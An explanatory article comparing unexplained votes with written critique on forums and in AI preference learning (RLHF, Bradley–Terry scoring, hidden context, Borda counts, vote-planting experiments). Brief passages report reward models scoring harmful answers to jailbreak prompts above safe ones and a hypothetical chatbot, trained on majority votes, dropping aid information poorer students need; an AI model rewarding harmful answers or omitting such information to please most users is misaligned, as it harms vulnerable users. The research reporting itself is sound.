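# Feedback without reasons in online communities and in preference learning

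## Votes, written critique and what each is used for

Feedback without reasons is a judgement of someone's work with no explanation. On a forum, it is an upvote or a downvote. In a chat with an AI assistant, it is a thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or a choice between two answers. Here, "vote" means any of these. A rationale is a written reason attached to a vote, and critique is text that says what is wrong or right in a piece of work and sometimes how to fix it. Forums sort their pages by votes and AI developers train language models on them, so the information lost when a vote has no rationale matters to both.

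### What the recipient cannot tell

If a forum comment has a score of minus 4 and no replies, its author can see that some readers disliked it, but very little else. The counterpart in AI training is an answer that lost a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of this kind of training, includes a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on AI answers. A user had asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The example contains only the question, the two answers and the user's preference.

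The recipient cannot tell in either case which quality decided the judgement. Accuracy is the natural guess for the winning answer, since Zuma had left office years before, but that answer was also longer, used full sentences and included a caution. Any of those could have swayed someone who did not know the right name. Forum votes are at least as open to interpretation. In *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?*, Priestley and Mesoudi (2015) identified 29 recurring reasons for voting from 180 comments in Reddit threads on the subject, then asked 489 users to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. Wanting other people to see the content averaged 4.27, keeping to the site's norms 3.71, and disagreement with the opinion 2.69, though Priestley and Mesoudi suspect that some respondents were unwilling to admit to the last. The variety of reasons is more useful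 than the exact averages, which deserve little weight because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits in 2013.

An author can't tell from a score alone which passage is at fault or how to fix it. In September 2025, *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (soycarts, 2025) proposed that LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality, should require anyone who downvotes a post to pick a reaction or write a note of at least 30 characters. By the next day the post stood at minus 15 after 10 votes, then at minus 17 after 12, though it later climbed back to minus 4. With only the score to go on, soycarts put it down to a dislike of contrarian views and added a section to illustrate the proposal. A reader, Drake Morrison, then commented that the post was confusing because it discussed "my recommendation" before saying what the recommendation was. The new section had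 caused this problem, and soycarts fixed it by moving the recommendation to the top. The silent voters may have had quite different complaints.

The total also mostly does not show how strongly people felt. If ten votes add up to fifteen points, some of them counted for more than one point, but the total does not separate strong dislike from mild dislike. It also does not show whether the voters agreed with one another. If each vote counts for one point, a score of minus 4 can come from four votes against, or from 24 against and 20 in favour. Even the four voters may have had different objections, in which case no single change would satisfy them all.

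### Ranking, teaching and informing

How much this matters depends on how the feedback is used. Sites can use it to rank content, authors can use it to improve, and other readers can use it to decide whether to trust what they are reading.

Votes suit ranking well, because sorting a page requires only an order, which vote totals supply. They also work well for ranking AI models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers, lets them pick one or call a tie, and builds a public leaderboard from the choices. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within some eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

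The best evidence on how well feedback teaches comes from schools. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies with about 61,000 participants and sorted the feedback by how much information it contained. Plain reward or punishment, the nearest thing to a vote, had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations on the outcome, which was usually some form of achievement. The average was 0.46 for corrective feedback, which typically marks an answer right or wrong and supplies the correct one, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped students see why they had gone wrong and how to avoid it next time. Of the effects on motivation, 21 per cent were negative, and 86 per cent of the interventions that produced those negative effects were uninformative rewards or punishments.

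These averages come from different studies with different pupils, and results varied widely within each group, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.99 does not measure what adding reasons would do in any one classroom. Forum authors are also not pupils, and the voters are strangers with no duty to teach. The finding that a bare verdict teaches something, and an explained one usually teaches more, is still a fairly strong analogy, but training experiments are needed to settle how an AI model learns.

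Other readers can skip a comment at minus 4 and save the time, but they cannot check whether the earlier readers were right. They can check a written objection and, if it is mistaken, answer it or vote it down. This was central to soycarts's proposal, in which readers would vote on both the critic's note and the author's reply. A similar problem of checking arises in AI development, where developers give annotators, who judge model answers for training or testing, pages of instructions on what to prefer. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot see whether the finished model reflects those instructions, because companies keep the process closed. Publishing bare choices would only partly help, since a choice does not show whether the annotator followed the instructions or personal taste.

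### How preference labels train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and has then been trained further on good answers written by people. Liu and colleagues describe the steps that follow.

The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Finally, the original model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty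 limits how far the model moves from its starting point, because unrestricted training tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

The annotator's choice therefore reaches the language model only through the score. According to Lambert, that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and whatever the interface nudged people towards. The standard record of prompt, winner and loser has no field for any reason the annotator had.

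The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that an annotator will choose A. If the annotator does choose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chooses B, training moves them closer together, and by a larger amount because the prediction was further off. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where they best fit the annotators' choices.

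This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart, so the labels cannot show whether both answers were excellent or both were poor. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. A 73 per cent share could come from people who all lean mildly towards A, or from a firm majority that wants brevity and a firm minority that wants detail, and the fitted scores would be the same.

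Many datasets do record how much better the winner was, on a scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", but the plain formula can't use this information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews developers' attempts to fix this. For the Llama 2 models, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the score difference, ranging from 0 for "negligibly better" to as much as 3 for "significantly better". With a margin of 3, the difference of 1 in the example counts as minus 2, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, and training pushes the scores much further apart. Meta's researchers had to pick the margins by hand, whereas the model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the boundaries between grades from the data. It predicted the strength of unseen preferences to within one grade about 85 per cent of the time. Strength of preference can therefore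 be recovered if raters are asked for it, but the grades still don't show what criterion the raters used.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed reference model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with the change in its log-probability from the reference model.

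### Thumbs on single answers

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat rates one answer without comparing it to another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) defines this signal as a 1 or a 0 attached to one conversation and one response, and uses the heart emoji that users can add to a reply as its example. Lambert names Kahneman–Tversky Optimization as a method for training on such labels.

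A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so a hard question or a bad mood can affect the vote. In a comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so these effects largely cancel out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in live use, found that the balance of positive to negative labels varied a good deal between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model trained on these labels could then score well by recognizing the type of task without assessing the quality of the answer. However, a thumbs-down can show that an answer was bad outright, which a comparison between two bad answers cannot.

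Users also choose when to give a thumbs up or down, and they seldom do. In a sample of 400,000 turns of conversation with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely sparse compared with signals from users' behavior. It attributed this to the fact that pressing the button does almost nothing to help users finish their task. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant through about 36,000 turns. The tone of users' next messages provided a usable signal in about two thirds of conversations, far more than thumbs did.

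### The case for votes

Votes are quick and easy to give. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. Most people could choose within seconds but would have some trouble defending the choice. People can judge work they could not have produced, and a system that accepts votes can use that ability without asking for reasons. The data is still expensive in bulk. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. He says written critique carries more information than votes but is harder to collect, and that developers do not often use it extensively.

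Votes are also easy to add up. If 60 per cent of a site's readers would approve of a post, 100 independent voters will usually land within ten points of that figure, even if individuals make mistakes. By contrast, somebody has to read and reconcile 100 critiques. But voters can usually see the running score, so their votes may not be independent. Priestley and Mesoudi cite an experiment in which planted upvotes raised the chance of later positive ratings by 32 per cent.

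Votes also let people who write slowly, or in a second language, take part with the same influence as fluent writers. If a forum considered only written reasons, people who write well and have time to spare would have more influence.

Voting without commenting is also safer. The first reply to soycarts's post linked to an earlier discussion of the same idea. soycarts took the link for a downvoter's reason, called the reasoning flawed and downvoted the reply. The commenter then explained that the link had not been a reason for downvoting, and soycarts reversed the votes. The exchange ended politely, but someone who had only voted would not have had to explain anything.

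These advantages make it risky to require a reason with every vote. Morrison warned soycarts that demanding more of readers' time "is a losing proposition". Some readers would stop voting and others would type a few empty words just to submit their vote, so the ranking would get worse and the author would learn little. Some sites compromise by letting voters attach a ready-made label.

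## Theory: what votes leave out, singly and added together

Information theory sets a ceiling on what one vote can convey. Its unit is the bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average when one of them was the safer guess. A thumb or a choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit on average. If answer A was already 90 per cent certain to win, the average falls to

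0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Most of this information comes from upsets. B wins one time in ten, but each of those wins carries 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for a win by A.

A written comment can take far more than two forms, so it can carry more than the one bit that limits an up-or-down vote. But its value depends on how far it narrows down what better work would look like, not on how many bits it holds. A random string of letters holds more bits than an English sentence of the same length, because English is partly predictable, but the string is useless to an author.

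### Learning from a critic's words

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) built a theory around that idea in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner makes one attempt per round. Each attempt has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a critic's words, never the reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, each detailed enough to determine any attempt's reward and the feedback it would receive. In film recommendation, one hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films made this century.

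The learner also needs what Xu and colleagues call a hypothesis verifier to check these hypotheses against the feedback. It takes an attempt, the critic's response and a hypothesis, and returns zero if they are consistent and a penalty otherwise. A hypothesis that gets a zero may still be wrong, just as a program that passes its tests may still have bugs.

Their example is a game of guessing coin tosses. The chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner does not know which. It guesses heads, and the feedback is "match". A coin that never lands heads could not have produced that feedback, so the verifier penalizes the first hypothesis but not the other two. A verdict of "match" or "miss" alone carries at most one bit of information. If the critic also says that the coin seems to favour tails, the learner has reason to doubt 0.5 as well, after a single toss.

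Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a task is under a given kind of feedback. A new attempt is open if two hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far disagree about how good it would be. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible run of attempts in which each one was open when its turn came. If it is small, a few rounds of feedback are enough to determine how good every attempt would be. It extends the eluder dimension, an older measure that does the same for learners who see only rewards.

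In their main example, a hidden solution has L steps with S options at each, and an attempt earns a reward only if every step is right. A six-digit lock is one case, with L = 6 and S = 10.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Transfer eluder dimension (order of magnitude) | Most wrong tries on a six-digit lock |
|---|---|---|
| That it is wrong | S^L | 999,999 |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 54 |
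| Place of the first error and its correction | L | 6 |
| Full solution | constant | 1 |

If the critic says only "wrong", each wrong try rules out just one of the million possible six-digit codes. If the critic also points out the first wrong digit, the learner can work from left to right and will make at most 54 wrong tries, nine for each of the six places. If the critic gives the correct digit too, each wrong try settles one more place.

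The learner may need as many as 999,999 guesses mainly because it can only submit whole codes, not because each verdict is limited to one bit. Singling out one code in a million takes about 20 bits, so someone who could ask whether the code is below 500,000, and keep halving the range, would need only 20 yes-or-no answers. A guess at the whole code is almost certain to be wrong, so the first verdict carries only about 0.00002 bits.

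Comparisons can also do much better than the top row. If a judge always prefers the code with more correct digits and may call a tie, the learner can submit pairs of codes that differ only in the first digit, 0 against 1, then 2 against 3, and so on. At most five comparisons will find that digit, so 30 will find all six digits without any explanation from the judge. But the learner has to know that the judge is counting correct digits, and a real annotator's criterion is usually unknown.

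In another example from Xu and colleagues, the hidden solution is a string of zeros and ones, and the critic marks each position right or wrong. If the critic gave only one verdict on the whole string, finding a 20-digit solution could take 1,048,575 wrong tries, but with a mark for each position, one attempt reveals the whole answer. Those marks are 20 votes, one for each position. At least in this example, the gain comes from showing where the errors are, and a forum could get some of this benefit by letting readers vote on separate paragraphs.

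### When critique fails to help

Critique is most useful in a case like the lock, where a single wrong digit makes an attempt fail and almost all attempts do. Proofs and computer programs are somewhat similar. But most forum posts have many acceptable versions, and a partly improved draft usually gets a better reception.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that assign different rewards, then the transfer eluder dimension, suitably scaled, is no larger than the eluder dimension for rewards alone. Critique that contains the verdict, even implicitly, is therefore no harder to learn from than the verdict alone. But some critique doesn't contain the verdict, since an editor who lists five faults in an essay may still think it the best of the year.

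They also give a learning method, HELiX, with a guarantee. It keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If some attempt is best under all of them, it makes that attempt, and otherwise it tries whatever looks best under the most optimistic one. Its regret, meaning the total reward it loses by not making the best attempt every time, grows no faster than about

T^(3/4) × √d

where T is the number of rounds and d is the transfer eluder dimension. (The full bound has a further factor for the variety of hypotheses.) Since this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Learners who see rewards can usually manage √T, which is better over a long run. HELiX matches that only under stronger assumptions about the verifier, so the advantage of rich feedback lies in a smaller d.

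The guarantee depends on conditions that human critics and learners often fail to meet. The truth has to be among the learner's hypotheses. An author who has never considered that the opening is confusing may read every complaint as hostility to the thesis. The learner also has to understand the feedback and know how good each attempt would be if a given hypothesis were true. Finally, the feedback has to be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any rival. Random errors then cancel out, but a reader who dislikes the conclusion and always complains about the footnotes instead will mislead the author no matter how many comments that reader leaves.

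If the verifier's average error is Δ, the guarantee worsens by an amount of order √Δ in every round, and further rounds do not reduce this loss. An error of 0.01 could worsen it by something like 0.1 per round, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. In the lock example, a critic who wrongly gives the fourth digit as 7 leads a trusting learner to discard 900,000 codes, including the correct one. A verdict of "wrong" rules out only the code just tried, so it eliminates the correct code only if the learner has entered it.

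Text can also be empty. For feedback such as random text, the transfer eluder dimension is infinite, and no amount of it will help.

Xu and colleagues point out that the dimension can be infinite even when the task is trivial. This can happen if the critic names the best answer whatever the learner does, because the value of all the other answers stays unknown. A large dimension therefore does not prove that a task is hard. Their experiments, on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper, also do not show how written feedback compares with votes. HELiX scored higher than a model that reasoned its way to one move at a time, but both received written feedback.

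### What a 60:40 split can mean

Collecting more votes reduces chance error, but other doubts remain however many votes come in.

If 60 per cent of votes on a question favour answer A and 40 per cent favour answer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At least three quite different populations would produce this same difference.

| Population | Votes for A | Same person switches when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
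|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 40% | 80% |

A developer should treat these cases differently. If everyone slightly prefers A, one model that slightly favors A is enough. If people are split into two firm camps, each camp may need different answers. If most people don't care, the comparison is hardly worth training on.

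Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot show whether people have a lasting disagreement or no preference. The votes reveal only the overall lean, and within limits that depend on that lean, any mixture of the two could produce the same votes. If two populations have the same lean but different mixtures, any test that uses only these votes will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

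Two changes to the ballot fix this without asking for reasons. Letting people abstain shows where preferences are missing, and asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. In all three populations, two different voters disagree 48 per cent of the time. If people asked twice contradict their own first answer just as often, nobody holds a firm view. The further that rate falls below 48 per cent, the more of the disagreement between voters is lasting.

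This requires the site or developer to know which votes came from the same person, though not who that person is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that, without information about annotators, none of the usual methods that fit a model by minimizing its average error can reliably estimate how much the score difference between two answers varies from person to person, even with unlimited data.

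The repair is harder to apply in practice. The proof assumes that, given a person's settled opinion, their second answer does not depend on their first. Real people remember what they chose and like to be consistent, which would make weak leanings look like firm ones. The repair may also take a lot of data. For one question, with the margins that Saravanan and colleagues used in their simulations, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs for a 95 per cent guarantee. The simulations did well with 64 or fewer, but their artificial voters obeyed the model exactly.

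### Hidden context and the Borda count

Suppose the developer does find two firm camps. The votes still omit how much each camp has at stake. If the 60 per cent each gain 1 from answer A and the 40 per cent each lose 5, A wins the vote, yet its average value is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If the minority lost only 0.5 each, the average would be plus 0.4, and the votes would be identical.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a few seconds but leaves some poorer students unaware of aid that could help them afford college.

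A user's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and a passing mood. The researchers prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. In voting, the Borda count gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Here, it is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers.

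Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats B in 60 per cent of votes and C in 60 per cent, so it averages 60 per cent. Answer B beats A in 40 per cent and C in all of them, so it averages 70 per cent. Answer C averages 20 per cent. The reward model will give B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative.

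That isn't obviously a bad result, since nobody ranks B last and 40 per cent rank A last. But it depends on C, which hardly anyone wants. Without C in the data, A would win. The choice of weak answers in a comparison set can therefore decide which of two strong ones wins. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to lie whenever their labels are used to train a shared model.

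The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can assign any scores at all. They also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. Ordinary carelessness might fit that description. Opinion about the Pell Grant doesn't, because it varies far more than opinion about most advice. They prove that in such cases no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

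A Borda count uses an answer's place in each person's ranking and disregards how strongly they feel. Ignoring stakes has some merit because a small group with extreme views cannot dominate just by caring more, but this can protect people or harm them, depending on the group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied the effect of hidden context in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons from annotators who judged helpfulness with comparisons from annotators who judged harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each prompt had a safe answer and a harmful one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 per cent of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7 per cent and the combined model 25.1 per cent. The harmlessness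 model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither half was enough on its own. Adding one word to each label to name the criterion would have let developers train the two models separately and choose how to weigh them.

Some of this can be recovered even without that word. The method their paper is named after has the reward model output a range of plausible scores for each answer. When one version used a cautious rule, ranking answers by the low end of the range, it preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4 per cent of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. This does not contradict the proof by Saravanan and colleagues, because the proof takes each question separately and assumes nothing about how opinions are distributed, while the score ranges rely on assumptions about that distribution and on patterns across many questions. A wide range is a sign that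 something is missing from the data, but the cause could equally be conflicting criteria, disagreement between people or inconsistency.

### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

The three-answer example also shows a limit of the Bradley–Terry model, because no set of scores can reproduce all three results. B beats C every time and A usually beats B, so the model implies that A should almost never lose to C, but A loses to C 40 per cent of the time.

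Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the comparisons encode only the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt. They worked out that when no scores fit those probabilities, training converges on the scores that come closest, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fit the formula and 6.6 points when they did not. With more data, the first error shrinks towards zero, but the second falls only to a level above zero.

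They also say the formula is safe if, for any prompt, the winning and losing answers come from independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. This condition may fail if someone made the winner by editing the loser. That is awkward for anyone who wants to turn critiques into preference labels, because revising an answer after a critic corrects it produces such a pair.

Developers can learn more from votes without reasons by choosing better pairs to compare. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning is faster when the true scores are far apart and when the compared pairs connect the kinds of answers the model will later rank. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF, much of which concerns safety, gave 74.0 per cent accuracy. SHP, which infers preferences from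 votes on Reddit comments, gave 78.4 per cent despite smaller score gaps, and it had by far the best links to the test questions. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave 82.2 per cent. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

### Recording how much better

Even with only one voter, votes would not show how much is at stake in each choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better wording on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model the developer would prefer, because the data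 don't record the size of each win.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose the winner. It would therefore treat fixing a glaring spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with sound advice as equal improvements, since nearly everyone would choose the better text in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one vote on each pair, so there is no frequency from which to infer strength.

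Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. The payments were hypothetical. In one pair, the losing answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the amount after rescaling was 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the amount was 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had the advantage of training on the quantity it had to predict, so the result mainly shows that the amounts follow a pattern. Whitfill and Slocum also report gains on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests.

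Graded labels such as "slightly better" are an easier way to record strength of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a model that learns the boundaries between grades with a plain Bradley–Terry model on a standard test of reward models. Their model made 282 errors, 35 per cent fewer than the plain model's 433. The average score gap in favour of the wrong answer also shrank by 87 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the two models may use different scales. When the researchers shifted every label by one grade, accuracy hardly changed because the boundaries moved to compensate.

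A scale with a top grade still cannot register very large stakes. Suppose 90 per cent of people gain 1 from an answer and 10 per cent lose 20, an average of minus 1.1. If the gains count as 1 and the losses as the maximum of 3, the average becomes plus 0.6, and the harmful answer wins. Sums of money have no maximum, but what people can pay depends on their wealth. A student who needs a grant may be able to pay very little for news of it. Whitfill and Slocum put annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by that person's own spread. This removes differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much people have at stake. That loss matters less for their purpose, capturing the preferences of a single developer, than it would for a forum or a public chatbot.

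### When the premises win and the conclusion loses

Votes can also conflict even when stakes play no part. Suppose a post argues that a town should close its high street to cars because the closure would reduce pollution and the shops would keep their customers. Three readers agree that the conclusion is right if both premises are true and wrong otherwise.

| | Less pollution? | Shops keep customers? | Close the street? |
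|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | yes | no | no |
| Reader 2 | no | yes | no |
| Reader 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If they vote on the conclusion, the post ends up at minus 1. A majority accepts each premise, but the author might reasonably suppose from the score that the argument had failed. The two readers who voted against the conclusion hold opposite views on both premises. Either could be persuaded, but a reply that answers one reader's objection won't answer the other's.

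The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a claim for breach of contract succeeds only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose one of three judges accepts both points, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second. They would find for the defendant if they voted on the outcome, but against the defendant if they voted on each point. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma and show that it can be more extreme. In one of their cases, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the cost is bearable. Yet all three workers oppose the plan, because each rejects a different one of these premises.

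Better counting will not remove the problem, because List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of rational individual opinions, give everyone equal influence, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group has to give up at least one of these. It can let the majority's views on the premises decide the conclusion, even if the majority rejects that conclusion, or it can follow the majority on the conclusion and overrule it on a premise. If the three readers wrote down their reasons, the author would learn why the post lost, but the reasons would not settle what the readers think as a group.

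The conflict does not arise in every group. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting stays consistent if people can line up so that, on every proposition, everyone who agrees is on one side of everyone who disagrees. Some political disputes come close to this. The three readers cannot line up this way, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. A score of minus 1 does not indicate which kind of group produced it.

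Separate votes on the premises would reveal the pattern, again without written reasons, and even anonymous totals are enough here. If two readers accept the first premise, two accept the second and one accepts the conclusion, then exactly one reader accepts both premises and the other two accept one each. But someone has to list the premises before anyone can vote on them, and soycarts probably would not have listed the misplaced recommendation that Drake Morrison noticed.

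## Experiments on groups that share votes, reasons or both

To find out what reasons add, researchers would have to randomly assign people to share votes, reasons, both or neither, and compare the results. On live forums, they have mostly planted votes on some posts and left others alone, which is easier because a script can cast thousands of votes but can't write thousands of sincere objections. These experiments show how votes affect a discussion, but not whether reasons would have done better. Experiments on expert panels and written deliberation come closer to testing the effect of reasons.

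### Planted votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), studied about 101,000 comments on a social news site. They gave some comments a random first vote, up or down, and left the rest alone. A planted upvote increased later positive ratings by 32 per cent, the figure Priestley and Mesoudi cite, and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. A planted downvote made no lasting difference on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the downvote and others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

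In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) describe a similar experiment they ran on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability, and recorded the score four days later. A second program did the same with 96,486 comments. They subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups.

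| Items | Order on the page | Final score after a planted upvote | Final score after a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | By recency | +25% | No lasting change |
| Reddit posts | By votes | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments | By votes, within each thread | No clear change in the average | −37.4% |

The Reddit averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so a typical author would not have noticed any effect. But an upvoted post was 24.6 per cent more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000.

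An early vote can influence later ones in at least two ways. Voters may take the running score as a sign of quality, or the vote may change how many people see the item. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues used, a planted vote could not move a comment up the page, so its effect must have come from readers' reactions to the score. Taylor considers the possibility that an upvote attracts people who vote up more often, without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers could check this because they had followed the same users over time and knew when each one voted up, voted down or abstained. The planted votes drew more voters, but the mix of voters did not change noticeably. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

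On Reddit, votes also determine a post's position. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who see a post vote it up and 0.5 per cent vote it down. With 1,000 viewers, it ends up at plus 15. If an early upvote lifts it to a place where 3,000 people see it, it ends up at plus 45, even though people vote on it at the same rates. The extra viewers raise the score only because upvotes outnumber downvotes. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to visibility, though their design can't separate it from the influence of the score itself.

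A downvote hurt comments much more than posts. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that in long threads a single downvote could push a comment out of view. Readers can't correct an unfair score on a comment they never see, which may be why the downvoted comments on Reddit did not recover as those on the other site had.

Both experiments compare votes with no votes. Because the researchers chose at random which items to treat, the treated and untreated items were equally good on average, so quality doesn't explain the gaps in their final scores. A high score that an author takes as praise is partly due to luck.

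Later readers can check a written reason instead of trusting a vote count, but written opinions also sway people. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached about a million American users. Opposing comments raised reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15 to 43 per cent compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organization. The organization could easily have mistaken the extra activity for success. Donati and Song compared comments with no comments, so they did not test whether a dislike count would have had the same effects.

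### Votes as encouragement

Votes also affect whether people keep contributing. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, randomly gave no, one or two anonymous upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Their final sample had 22,856 questions, each from a different user. Within four weeks, 28.8 per cent of the upvoted users had asked another question and 18.4 per cent had answered somebody else's, compared with 27.1 per cent and 16.3 per cent of the others. A second upvote had no additional effect.

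The effect on asking had faded by twelve weeks, but the effect on answering had not. An upvote makes a question more visible, so someone is more likely to answer it, and Wachs and colleagues estimate that a substantial share of the effect on answering came about this way. Part of a vote's apparent effect was therefore due to the written replies it helped to attract. The votes also had some practical value, since each one added 10 points of reputation, which unlocks privileges on the site, and the median user started with only 15.

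This experiment also compared votes with no votes. The closest experiment with stated reasons is in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026). Reddit users received a small award with a message that praised their logic, empathy or moral integrity, or told them that they had won a lottery. Half of the messages came from an account that looked human and half from an obvious bot. The experiment had 2,442 users in nine groups, including a control group that received nothing.

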